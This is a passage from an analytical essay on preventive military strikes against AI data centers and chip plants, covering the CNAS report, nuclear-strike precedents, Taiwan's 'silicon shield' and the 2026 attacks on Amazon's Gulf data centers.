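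AI that could find missile submarines or mobile launchers would be more dangerous, because it would threaten the other side's nuclear forces. A country that expected its rival to have such a system soon might bomb the data centers while its own nuclear deterrent still worked. It would face use-or-lose pressure over its missiles, and destroying the data centers might relieve that pressure. Governments would have less reason to attack if they believed Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent.

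The last weeks before a breakthrough could also resemble a nuclear crisis. A government that believed its rival was about to complete a superintelligence would feel it had to act within days. The leading state, expecting this, might skip safety tests to finish sooner. It might even attack the missiles and aircraft that threatened its data centers, which would give the trailing state a reason to use them quickly. This would be a true first-strike problem, but it requires both sides to believe that superintelligence will arrive at a distinct moment and to agree roughly on when. If AI improves gradually, as Mazarr expects, there may be no such moment.

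Even if the AI race has no finish line, each side's precautions could leave the other less time to attack. If a country announced that it would move its best chips to protected sites within two years, a rival considering an attack would know that it had two years left. This spiral would follow a similar logic to the one Schelling described, but more slowly, because building takes longer than launching a missile.

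### The CNAS report and the reaction in China

In August 2026 *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to study how it might stop China from building AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program and was a national security official in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when it will arrive, and examines the choices Washington and Beijing would face as they pursue it, as one of them gets close, when only one has it, and when both do.

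News coverage made the report sound like a call to attack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that advice to Stokes in its headline. He actually recommends a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene". His eight other recommendations include creating diplomatic channels with China on AI, finding better ways to track progress toward AGI, and preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

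Stokes considers both attacks on data centers that already run a Chinese AGI and preventive attacks before China has one. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, he discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls kinetic attack the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

At an online event about the report, he said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working through such scenarios. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* describes the task as assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. The agencies would also have to judge whether an attack was feasible and whether it might start a general war between the two countries. In effect, he wants them to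 estimate *p*, *s* and *C* before a crisis.

There is a good case for studying a strike early, because a government that had never done so might badly overestimate what one could achieve. An exercise could also lead officials to rule it out. But preparation gives leaders an option they would otherwise lack, and China cannot easily tell a study from a plan. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, said that striking data centers over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless.

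Stokes's own analysis gives several reasons to put *p* low. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because the state would have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. AGI is also not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. And AGI may arrive so gradually that nobody can say when a country has it, in which case a rule such as "strike before China gets AGI" would not tell officials when to act.

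The United States also leads by some months in the most advanced models, so Stokes's scenario depends on a surprise Chinese breakthrough. For now, the United States has stronger conventional forces but less reason to attack, because it is ahead. China has more reason to fear falling behind, but it is less able to hit distant targets with conventional weapons and would have many more large data centers to hit. This mismatch between motive and ability makes a preventive strike less likely than the two countries' unequal vulnerability alone suggests, though a Chinese breakthrough could remove the mismatch.

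An opinion piece in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times called the CNAS report "highly inflammatory" and compared the use of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. The article pointed to the think tank's ties to the American government, including those of its co-founder Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, and concluded that countries urgently needed to cooperate openly on AI.

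Hu Xijin, the former editor-in-chief of Global Times, went further in a Weibo post reported by the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. He wrote that China should treat an American attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate without hesitation, beginning with American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region and also hitting the American mainland. He wrote that China could strike the mainland with a conventional warhead on an intercontinental missile, at a cost of no more than a few hundred million yuan. He also called for China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible.

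Hu presented this as a way to avoid war. He argued that nobody could rule out an attack if Americans thought China would not respond militarily, so China had to make its resolve plain in advance. He wants to raise Washington's estimate of *C*. His method is obviously dangerous because the United States could not be sure before impact that an intercontinental missile carried a conventional warhead. Neither Hu nor a newspaper opinion piece determines how China would act. Still, the exchange suggests how public talk of prevention could defeat its purpose. Chinese officials who read that Americans are considering strikes may conclude that the United States would also use superintelligence aggressively, which would raise Beijing's estimate of *p*.

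### Preventive strikes on nuclear programs

States have faced a similar decision about rivals' nuclear programs, and some have attacked. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear program in 2025. The three cases turned out very differently.

Iraq had bought the Osirak reactor from France, and Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it began operating. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favor, but Israel suffered little lasting harm.

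The Osirak raid may nevertheless have made the danger worse. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and found that the program had lacked a firm political commitment to build a weapon before the raid. Afterwards, Saddam backed a secret weapons program with far more money and people. It enriched uranium instead of making plutonium, so it did not need a large reactor that foreign inspectors could visit and aircraft could easily find. The American-led coalition that bombed Iraq in 1991 missed much of this program because its planners did not know where it was.

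The inequality allows for such a result. Let *p′* be the chance of domination after the strike. If the strike changes only that chance, then *s* equals (*p* − *p′*) / *p*. A strike that lowers the chance from 0.3 to 0.15 has an *s* of 0.5. If the strike makes the victim so determined that the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.4, *s* is about −0.33, and the attacker is worse off than before.

Defenders of the Osirak raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that a working reactor might have given it one. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 war, later thanked Israel for making his job easier. No one can know what would have happened without the raid, but French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium unnoticed, so the reactor was probably a slower route to a bomb than Israel feared. Iraq's secret program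 ended because Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to admit inspectors, not because of the raid.

Syria fits the case for preventive attack much better. It had secretly built a reactor in its eastern desert with North Korean help. President George W. Bush declined Israel's request to bomb the reactor, partly because American intelligence agencies had not confirmed that it belonged to a weapons program. Israel destroyed it on September 6, 2007, and did not publicly admit doing so until 2018. Israel's silence allowed Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to deny that there had been a reactor, so he was under little pressure to retaliate. Syria did not retaliate, and it is not known to have built another reactor.

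The Syrian case differs from an attack on a large AI power in several ways. Syria depended on a foreign supplier for one hidden building, and neither Syria nor Israel wanted to talk about the strike. The United States and China have many data centers and their own engineers to build more. The public would notice the loss of a data center that serves millions of customers, and the government that lost it would be under pressure to respond. The Syrian case is more relevant to a small country whose AI program depends on a single site and imported chips.

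Iran had many nuclear facilities, some deep underground. Israel began attacking them on June 13, 2025, along with air defenses, military commanders and nuclear scientists, and the United States bombed three of the main sites on June 22. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people, and attacked an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on June 24. American intelligence agencies made a preliminary estimate that Iran's program had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years.

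The attack also made the program harder to monitor. Before the war, international inspectors had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with them, and they could no longer verify where the material was. The attackers therefore had less reliable information for deciding whether to strike again. Less than a year later Iran and the United States were at war again, and during that war Iran attacked the Amazon data centers in the Gulf.

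These cases show that governments will attack to prevent a future threat, even on disputed evidence, and that the results vary widely. AI targets are easier to find than some nuclear ones, since the largest data centers are easy to spot, while Iraq could hide its later nuclear program in ordinary-looking buildings. But destroying chips leaves researchers and copies of the trained models untouched, just as bombing Osirak left Iraq with its scientists. A data center's purpose can also change from month to month, whereas a nuclear program's purpose is recognizable once inspectors find weapons-grade material.

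The three targets also all belonged to states without nuclear weapons. The cases where governments considered an attack and held back are a better guide to what the United States or China might do. In 1963 and 1964 American officials discussed how to stop China from getting the bomb, and unsuccessfully sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay China's program. In effect, he judged *p* and *s* to be low and *C* to be high. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first weapon in October 1964.

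By 1969 China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. After deadly clashes on the Sino-Soviet border, Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear sites, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react. The Soviet Union was far stronger, had plausible reasons to fear what China would become, and would have found a strike harder later, but it did not attack. China, which had been refusing to negotiate, returned to talks that autumn.

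## Taiwan's chip plants and Gulf data centers as hostages

Soviet hints of an attack probably helped bring China back to talks in 1969. A state could likewise gain more by threatening a rival's chip plant or data center than by destroying it. The facility would then be a hostage. Rulers once sent relatives to live at a rival's court as security for a treaty, and Schelling saw a similar arrangement in the Cold War, when each superpower's cities were exposed to the other's missiles.

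### When exposure restrains and when it tempts

A chip plant or data center gives leverage as a hostage only while it is intact. If Iran destroyed every American data center in the Gulf, Washington would have none left there to protect and a strong reason to retaliate. The threat also has to come with a believable promise to spare the facility if its owner complies, because an owner who expects to lose it anyway has no reason to give in.

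If a chip plant supplies both sides, both have a reason to leave it alone. A rival that gets nothing from the plant risks only retaliation by destroying it. An asset that an invader could capture and run may even be a reason to invade. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) gives the example of Japan, which seized the oil fields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War.

A Taiwanese company owns the island's chip plants, American firms buy much of their output, and China is the likely attacker. China could threaten to destroy the plants to keep the United States out of a war, and Taiwan or the United States could make the same threat to keep China from starting one.

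### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularized the term *silicon shield* in 2001 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects the island from attack. On this view, China would hesitate to start a war that cut off chips its own factories need, and the United States would defend Taiwan because it could not do without those chips. AI has strengthened the argument about the United States. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) reports that Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors and suggests that joint investment in AI could deepen Washington's interest in the island's security.

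In November 2026, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in the American magazine Foreign Affairs that the United States needed Taiwan to win its AI contest with China. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that a State Department spokesperson responded by praising Taiwan as a trading partner and a democracy, and welcomed TSMC's decision to invest another $100 billion in the United States. That brings the company's American total to $265 billion, and the new plants should eventually make the United States less dependent on Taiwan.

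Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that TSMC's American plants could give the United States a large economic interest in protecting Taiwan and help drag it into a war with China. In his view, guarding chip plants cannot justify fighting a nuclear power. Other analysts expect the American plants to have the opposite effect, because a United States with its own chip supply would have less need to defend Taiwan's. Both could be right at different times, since the business ties exist now and most of the American output will come later.

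It is hard to tell whether Taiwan's "silicon shield" has ever prevented a war. China has not invaded since TSMC became important, but it did not invade in the decades before that either, when American naval superiority was enough to explain its restraint.

Pham and Scholten think TSMC's dependence on other countries gives China less reason to invade, and that the usual argument gets this mechanism wrong. If TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, China could seize the plants and jump to the front of the industry. But TSMC's most advanced lines need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML needs German light sources and optics, most of the design software is American, and specialty chemicals come from Japan. Pham and Scholten call this network the "silicon testudo",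 after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields.

This is a good reason to expect that an invader would capture factories it could not run, but a weaker reason to expect that nobody will invade. Making the fabs worthless to a conqueror removes one motive for war, but China's claim to Taiwan is older than the fabs and would remain.

### The proposal to destroy the fabs

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed using Taiwan's chip plants to deter China from invading. They judge that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States fought to defend it. A Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China's armed forces aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. McKinney and Harris argue that if Taiwan and its allies cannot defeat an invasion, they should make sure China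 would lose more than it gained by succeeding. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole beneath a broken nest.

The most important threat Taiwan could make is to destroy TSMC's plants if China invades. China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, so its high-tech industries would stall during the war and suffer for years afterwards. Beijing might doubt that Taiwan would destroy its most valuable company. McKinney and Harris therefore suggest a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once an invasion is confirmed, along with plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers.

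They add other penalties, including economic sanctions, guerrilla resistance and the prospect that Japan, South Korea and Australia might build nuclear weapons, and concede that no single penalty would be enough. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would find peace more tolerable.

Their precedent is Sweden, which warned Nazi Germany that it would wreck its own iron ore mines if Germany invaded. But Sweden also kept selling Germany the ore, so Hitler had something to lose by attacking. The United States restricts China's access to TSMC's best chips, so China has less to lose if TSMC stops supplying it.

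The idea of destroying TSMC's plants has had some support in Washington. In 2023 Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman, suggested warning China that the United States would blow up TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. Elbridge Colby, who became the Pentagon's policy chief in 2025, had said that destroying TSMC would be imperative if China was about to capture it. He did not want to leave this to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors 'destroying TSMC' fabs if China invades Taiwan*.

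Taiwan's government rejects the idea of the United States destroying TSMC's plants. Chiu Kuo-cheng, then defense minister, said in response to Moulton that the armed forces would not tolerate the bombing of any facility on the island, Taiwan News reported. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official at the same event as Moulton, objected that losing TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. For Taiwan, an American threat to demolish its largest company also raises doubts about whether the United States is on its side, and Beijing has used those doubts. Global Times' *TSMC 'a piece of meat on the chopping block'* (2025) quotes a Chinese government spokesman who presented Colby's remarks as proof that Washington disregards Taiwan's interests.

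Eric Chan of the US Air Force objected that the threat was too small to matter. Roger Cliff of the US Army War College, in a podcast also called *Broken Nest* (2022), largely agreed. China exported over $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan alone, nearly 5 percent of its economy, and a war would probably end that trade. The destruction of the chip industry would add relatively little to those losses.

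Cliff also doubts that outsiders can calculate what losses China's leaders would accept to take Taiwan. China already trades with Taiwan almost without restriction, so formal unification would have mostly symbolic value, and a leader who achieved it would expect to go down in history as a hero. Leaders who thought they were about to lose Taiwan for good might accept almost any losses. Cliff still thinks the proposal has some merit, because anything that adds to China's losses from an invasion helps to deter one. But he would rely mainly on the ability to defeat an invasion, which he thinks the United States can keep.

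In October 2022 Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, argued against destroying TSMC's fabs. He was responding to reports that the White House had a contingency plan to demolish them and evacuate the company's engineers. Taiwan News quotes him as saying that under Chinese ownership "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg." Chen told legislators that foreign suppliers could halt production by cutting off parts and machines, no matter who controlled the plants.

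Some arithmetic shows how much his point weakens the threat. Let *L* be the cost to China of a long shutdown of the fabs, and *q* the chance that an invasion would cause one even if nobody had threatened it. A threat to destroy the fabs raises that chance to *r*. If *B* is what China's leaders expect to gain from an invasion after all its other costs, the threat changes their decision only when

*q* × *L* < *B* < *r* × *L*

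Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 20 and the threat makes a shutdown certain, so *r* is 1. If *q* is only 0.2, the threat deters leaders whose expected gain is between 4 and 20. If Chen is right that war would stop the plants anyway, *q* might be 0.9, and the threat deters only leaders whose expected gain is between 18 and 20. Chan objects that *L* is small next to the war's other costs and benefits, which would narrow the range further.

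McKinney and Harris could answer that if the fabs were only idle, Beijing might expect foreign governments to resume supplies within a year or two because the whole world would be short of chips. Destroying the plants would remove that hope and make *L* larger. But it would also leave nothing to bargain over once the war began, whereas foreign governments could offer to lift an embargo if China withdrew. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* also favors a chip embargo, and adds that Taiwan's armed forces would need TSMC's chips for their missiles.

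### How easily a fab stops

Taiwan and its partners may be able to disable the most important chipmaking machines without destroying them. In 2024 TechCentral carried a Bloomberg report that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely. According to unnamed people familiar with the matter, ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this, and the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion. They also said the machines need such frequent maintenance that they soon stop working without ASML's spare parts. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

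TSMC's own warning to invaders also depends on its foreign suppliers. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN that "nobody can control TSMC by force" and that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable. Pham and Scholten point out that he was talking about the supply network. It is not publicly known who would order a remote shutdown or at what point in a crisis. This may not matter much for deterrence, since Chinese planners would have to allow for a possible shutdown anyway.

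Chip plants are so delicate that an earthquake can stop production and ruin unfinished chips without damaging the building. In April 2024, the strongest earthquake to hit Taiwan in 25 years interrupted production at TSMC's plants. Over 70 percent of the company's equipment was running again within 10 hours, and all of it before the end of the third day, according to a TSMC statement published by the market research firm TrendForce. The plants had no power cuts or structural damage, and the EUV machines were unharmed, but TSMC still had to scrap some silicon wafers.

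A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on January 21, 2025 was weaker than the April 2024 earthquake but cost TSMC more. TSMC's *January 2025 Revenue Report and the Statement on the Impact of Earthquake* (2025) puts the loss at about NT$5.3 billion ($161 million) after insurance, while its *2024 Annual Report* puts the loss from the April earthquake at about NT$3 billion. The January loss was less than 1 percent of TSMC's expected sales for the quarter, and the company did not change its forecast for the year. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) reports that normal production resumed within a few days.

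TSMC's fabs restarted within a few days of the 2024 and 2025 earthquakes because the company still had electricity, staff, spare parts and foreign suppliers who wanted to help. An invasion or a blockade could deprive it of all four, and because Taiwan depends on imported fuel, electricity would be an early problem. The earthquakes support Chen's view that war would halt production even if nobody aimed at the fabs, but they provide little evidence of how long a bombed fab would take to repair.

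Evidence from actual attacks is thin. In October 2024 and again in January 2025, Ukrainian drones hit Kremniy EL, a plant in the Russian city of Bryansk that makes chips for Russian weapons using technology far older than TSMC's. After the January attack, the company said it had suspended work, and Russian state media reported damage to production buildings and a warehouse. Public reports do not establish how long the stoppage lasted or how much output Russia lost. The second attack suggests that the October damage had not closed the plant for good.

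Ukraine buys nothing from Kremniy EL, so it also had no reason to spare the company's plant. Losing Taiwan's chip plants would hurt both China and the United States, though not equally.

### Who depends on Taiwan in 2026

The United States depends on Taiwan's fabs for AI far more than China does. American rules keep the best AI chips out of China, although Washington has cleared Nvidia to sell around 10 Chinese companies its H200, an older model that TSMC makes. Other Nvidia chips reportedly reach China through smugglers in Southeast Asia. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* reports that Taiwan plans to criminalize unauthorized exports of such chips to China.

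| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Taiwan's best AI chips | Full; Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors (Stimson Center) | Restricted to licensed older models and smuggled chips (Pham and Scholten; Asianet Newsable) |
| Share of the world's high-end AI computing power | About 74%, on uncertain data (Pham and Scholten) | About 15%, on the same data |
| Advanced production at home | One TSMC fab running in Arizona in May 2026 (Stimson Center) | Growing, but without a working EUV machine of its own before 2030 at the earliest (Pham and Scholten) |
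| Supplies it could cut off | Chip design software | Gallium and germanium, minerals used in chips; exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024 (Stimson Center) |

If a war destroyed the fabs, American companies would lose most of their supply of new AI chips, while Chinese companies would lose a smaller supply and keep whatever their own plants could make. China might therefore narrow the American lead in AI even though both countries would lose chips, much as the trailing country might in an exchange of attacks on data centers. Any narrowing would be slow, because chips already in American data centers would keep working. China's other industries also still use Taiwanese chips, and China would suffer the wider harms of war that Cliff describes. A better position in AI could add to China's motives for a war over Taiwan, but the benefit seems too small and slow to cause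 one.

Both governments are trying to depend less on the island. President Trump's administration wants American plants to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of his term, which Taiwan calls impossible. The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) reports that the US commerce secretary has promised tariffs on chips from companies that do not manufacture in the United States. Tien Wu, an executive at the Taiwanese packaging company ASE, said he didn't think companies had a choice about moving production abroad.

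Taiwan's government has tried to limit the effect. After TSMC announced its latest American investment in July 2026, officials said they would keep the company's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Ketagalan Media's *From King Cotton to Managed Diffusion* (2026) argues that the more indispensable Taiwan becomes, the harder other countries work to replace it.

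Pham and Scholten blame American policy for part of this. Export controls push China to build its own supply chain, and once it has one, the threat of a cutoff no longer deters it. Efforts to bring chipmaking home reduce what the United States would lose if Taiwan fell, and perhaps its willingness to fight. Pham and Scholten do not object to a TSMC plant in Arizona, which still relies on Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, but oppose copying the whole supply chain in the United States. They want narrower controls with clear conditions for lifting them, so that China would have something to gain from restraint.

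Their advice assumes that the risk of war is spread over many years. Someone who expected an invasion by 2028 would care less about China's dependence in the 2030s and more about keeping the best chips from the Chinese military now. They acknowledge this, but reply that recent American policy has not consistently kept the chips away. In their view, Washington is giving China a reason to escape its dependence without delaying the country as much as strict controls might.

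It is uncertain how new chip plants in the United States would affect when China moves against Taiwan. If the plants reduce Washington's reason to defend Taiwan, China has reason to wait until they open. If China mainly wanted to damage American AI, it would have reason to act before then, while the United States still has no other source of chips. Waiting probably appeals more to Beijing, because its main aim is control of the island.

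### American computing power in the Gulf

Chip plants need helium, and Qatar produces 34 percent of the world's supply. The war with Iran forced Qatar to halt helium output in 2026. It also exposed American data centers in the Gulf to attack, including the Amazon sites that Iran hit in March.

Stargate UAE, a far larger target, is a cluster of data centers that Abu Dhabi is building for OpenAI and other American companies. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt. It should become the largest data center outside the United States, according to DW's *How the Iran war impacts Abu Dhabi's AI plans* (2026).

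Iran can threaten Stargate UAE with little risk to its own assets, because an attack would deprive American companies of chips and computing power that Iran doesn't use. The site also lacks the protection of being on American soil, and Iranian missiles and drones can reach it. Tehran has already declared 18 large technology companies legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute, and the March strikes made that threat more believable. As more chips are installed at the site, Washington will have more to lose there in any future confrontation with Iran.

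This leverage has limits. The United States began its war with Iran in February 2026 although American companies already had data centers in the Gulf, and the strikes on Amazon's facilities there did not make it stop fighting. A president who thinks Iran's nuclear program threatens American security is unlikely to back down to protect a data center. Because most American AI computing is in the United States, losing Stargate UAE would hurt OpenAI badly but would not stop American AI development.

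Iran may have more influence through the host country, the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Much of the UAE's plan for life after oil depends on AI, so it has strong reasons to press Washington for a ceasefire or to keep its territory out of a war. Iran could encourage this by offering to spare Stargate UAE as long as the country stayed neutral. The offer would have little effect if Iran seemed likely to attack the site anyway.

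The host can gain leverage over the United States as well. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a country with enough American data centers could extract concessions in a dispute, because the companies could not easily move. Washington has leverage of its own because it controls exports of American chips. The UAE cut its AI ties with China in 2023, and its state-backed AI company, G42, distanced itself from Chinese firms to get more American processors. But Washington has since loosened those controls. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf's Burgeoning AI Industry* notes that approved Emirati buyers, including G42, no longer need a separate export license for each purchase.

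Gulf governments have reason to hope that hosting American compute will protect them as the silicon shield is supposed to protect Taiwan. The more American AI companies depend on a site, the more Washington should want to defend it. Brookings sees this possibility as a danger, because the United States could acquire new military commitments without deciding to.

American investment did not keep Iran from attacking the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran cited American support for the AI industry to justify its strikes. Alhurra notes that the United States has acknowledged using Anthropic's Claude in its decisions on the war, which makes it harder to present the data centers as purely civilian. But both countries also hosted American forces, so Iran would probably have attacked them even without the data centers.

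Iran was also already at war with the United States. A shield of this kind works by making an attacker fear American involvement, so it has little effect on a country the United States is already bombing. Hosting American compute might still discourage a peacetime attack by a country that wanted to avoid war with the United States, but it gives a country already fighting that war another target.

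The UAE has not abandoned its AI plans in the first months of the war. DW quotes Sebastian Sons, a researcher at the German think tank CARPO, who says the country has invested too much in AI to turn back. Alhurra found no sign of a large-scale withdrawal by technology companies. They may be staying because they are confident the war will end, or simply because leaving would be expensive.

A rival could deny American companies the use of a foreign data center without attacking it. Vogt and Kollars give the example of Johor, a Malaysian state near Singapore where American and Chinese companies are both building data centers. They find a Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine, but think Beijing could press the Malaysian government to shut American firms out during a war. China would also have a reason to avoid bombing Johor, because Chinese companies have data centers there. The risk is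 greater in Taiwan, where Vogt and Kollars suggest that new AI data centers in the south of the island could give an invader something else to seize.

Brookings recommends that the United States decide which kinds of computing belong in which countries. American companies could train their most advanced models at home and use Gulf data centers mainly to serve customers. They could send those customers' requests elsewhere if they had spare chips. Iran would then have less to threaten, but the UAE would have a weaker claim on American protection and would still have to defend the data centers.

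## What attacks on data centers have done

A data center's usefulness as a target or a hostage depends on what a strike does to it. Analysts had little evidence of this before 2026, because no armed force was known to have bombed a commercial cloud company. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by two researchers at the British defense think tank RUSI, identifies Iran's strikes on Amazon in March as the first case. By the end of October, Iran, the United States, Russia and Ukraine had all attacked data centers.

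Most of these sites sold cloud services, storing data and running software for companies that rent computing power. A few also held machines for training AI. None was among the world's largest AI campuses.

### Amazon in the Gulf

Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on March 1, 2026, a day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. AWS at first said only that unidentified objects had created sparks and started a fire at one site. Emergency crews switched off the site's power and generators to contain the blaze, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. The Stack, a technology news site, found that AWS took nearly 36 hours from its first notice of disruption to confirm that drones were the cause. By then it had also lost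 a data center in Bahrain.

According to Fortune (2026), AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and that water from firefighting had caused further damage. Servers could therefore be out of use even if no drone had hit them.

AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into *availability zones*. Each zone is one or more data centers that AWS runs separately from the other zones, so that if one zone fails, others can take over. The March 1 strikes took out two of the UAE region's three zones. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the standard recovery plans failed because they assume a local problem, such as a fire or a power cut. Amazon's basic computing, storage and database services had large outages. Banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software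 failed across the region, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

Separate zones protect well against accidents because accidents rarely happen in two places at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each zone has a 1 percent chance of being out of service on any given day. If the failures are independent, at least two of the three zones will be down together on about 0.03 percent of days, or about one day in nine years. But an attacker who can reach one zone can often reach the next, so failures under attack are not independent, and the risk of losing two zones together is far higher.

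404 Media reported that AWS advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe. Customers are responsible for keeping such backups themselves, and those who had none outside the Gulf had to copy whatever data they could still reach.

It is disputed whether Iran meant to hit the site in Bahrain. AWS said a drone had struck close to the building, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack was deliberate, but this is weak evidence because Iran had an obvious reason to present a near miss as a success. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two sites in the UAE, because Iranian strikes on other Gulf targets had been fairly precise.

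The military effect is just as uncertain. The US military uses AWS for some of its work, but Kahn notes that outsiders don't know whether the strikes interrupted any of it. According to RUSI, Iran probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces were using these buildings.

In April AWS lost a second zone in its Bahrain region, and the whole region went offline. The cause was probably an attack that a CNN report dates to April 30 (*AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, carried by Egypt Independent, 2026). Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June to end the war but were exchanging fire again in July.

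Between July 18 and July 24, Iranian forces struck two sites in Bahrain, at Zallaq and Askar. The Askar site belongs to Bahrain Telecommunications Company (Batelco), which houses some of Amazon's equipment. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said on July 21 that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in the country. Altawell (2026) reported this claim in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* without independent confirmation.

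Bloomberg later compared photographs released by Iran with pictures from a European satellite and confirmed damage at both places, according to Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon*. The analyst who checked the satellite pictures said they did not show how bad the damage was. CNN, also citing satellite imagery, called the damage at Amazon's facility extensive. Better pictures were hard to get because the US government had asked the two main American satellite companies to restrict their coverage of the region. CNN counted at least five data centers attacked in and around the Gulf by early August, including one in Iran that the United States had hit.

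On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one particular zone of the three in the UAE. Work was continuing on the other two UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS promised an update on its UAE services in the coming months and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

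The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that AWS urged its customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone failed in March, and that most did so before the second failed in April. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same morning, customers would have had no such warning, and far more data would probably have been lost.

Bahrain is a poor guide to what a single drone can do, because Iran attacked there several times and AWS had little reason to rebuild during a war. The UAE is a somewhat better guide, because AWS reported only two direct hits there in March. By mid-September, AWS had written off the data in one zone and was still repairing the others, though an operator in peacetime, without the risk of another strike, might have finished repairs much sooner.

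### Internet companies in Kyiv

Russia damaged an important data center in Kyiv on July 2 and began striking data centers in quick succession in late September. A drone attack on September 23 disrupted the internet for around 100,000 households in and around the city, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's latest target*. By early October, Russian strikes had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies. One strike on a central business district killed four people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

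Recovery times varied widely. The internet provider Utels lost power at the data center that housed its core equipment but had most customers back online in about two hours, according to *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* (Antoniuk, 2026). Another provider, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half of its network. The web-hosting company MiroHost said the attack had destroyed the data center it used in Ukraine, and it could not estimate when service there would return, but 90 to 95 percent of its customers used equipment abroad and were unaffected.

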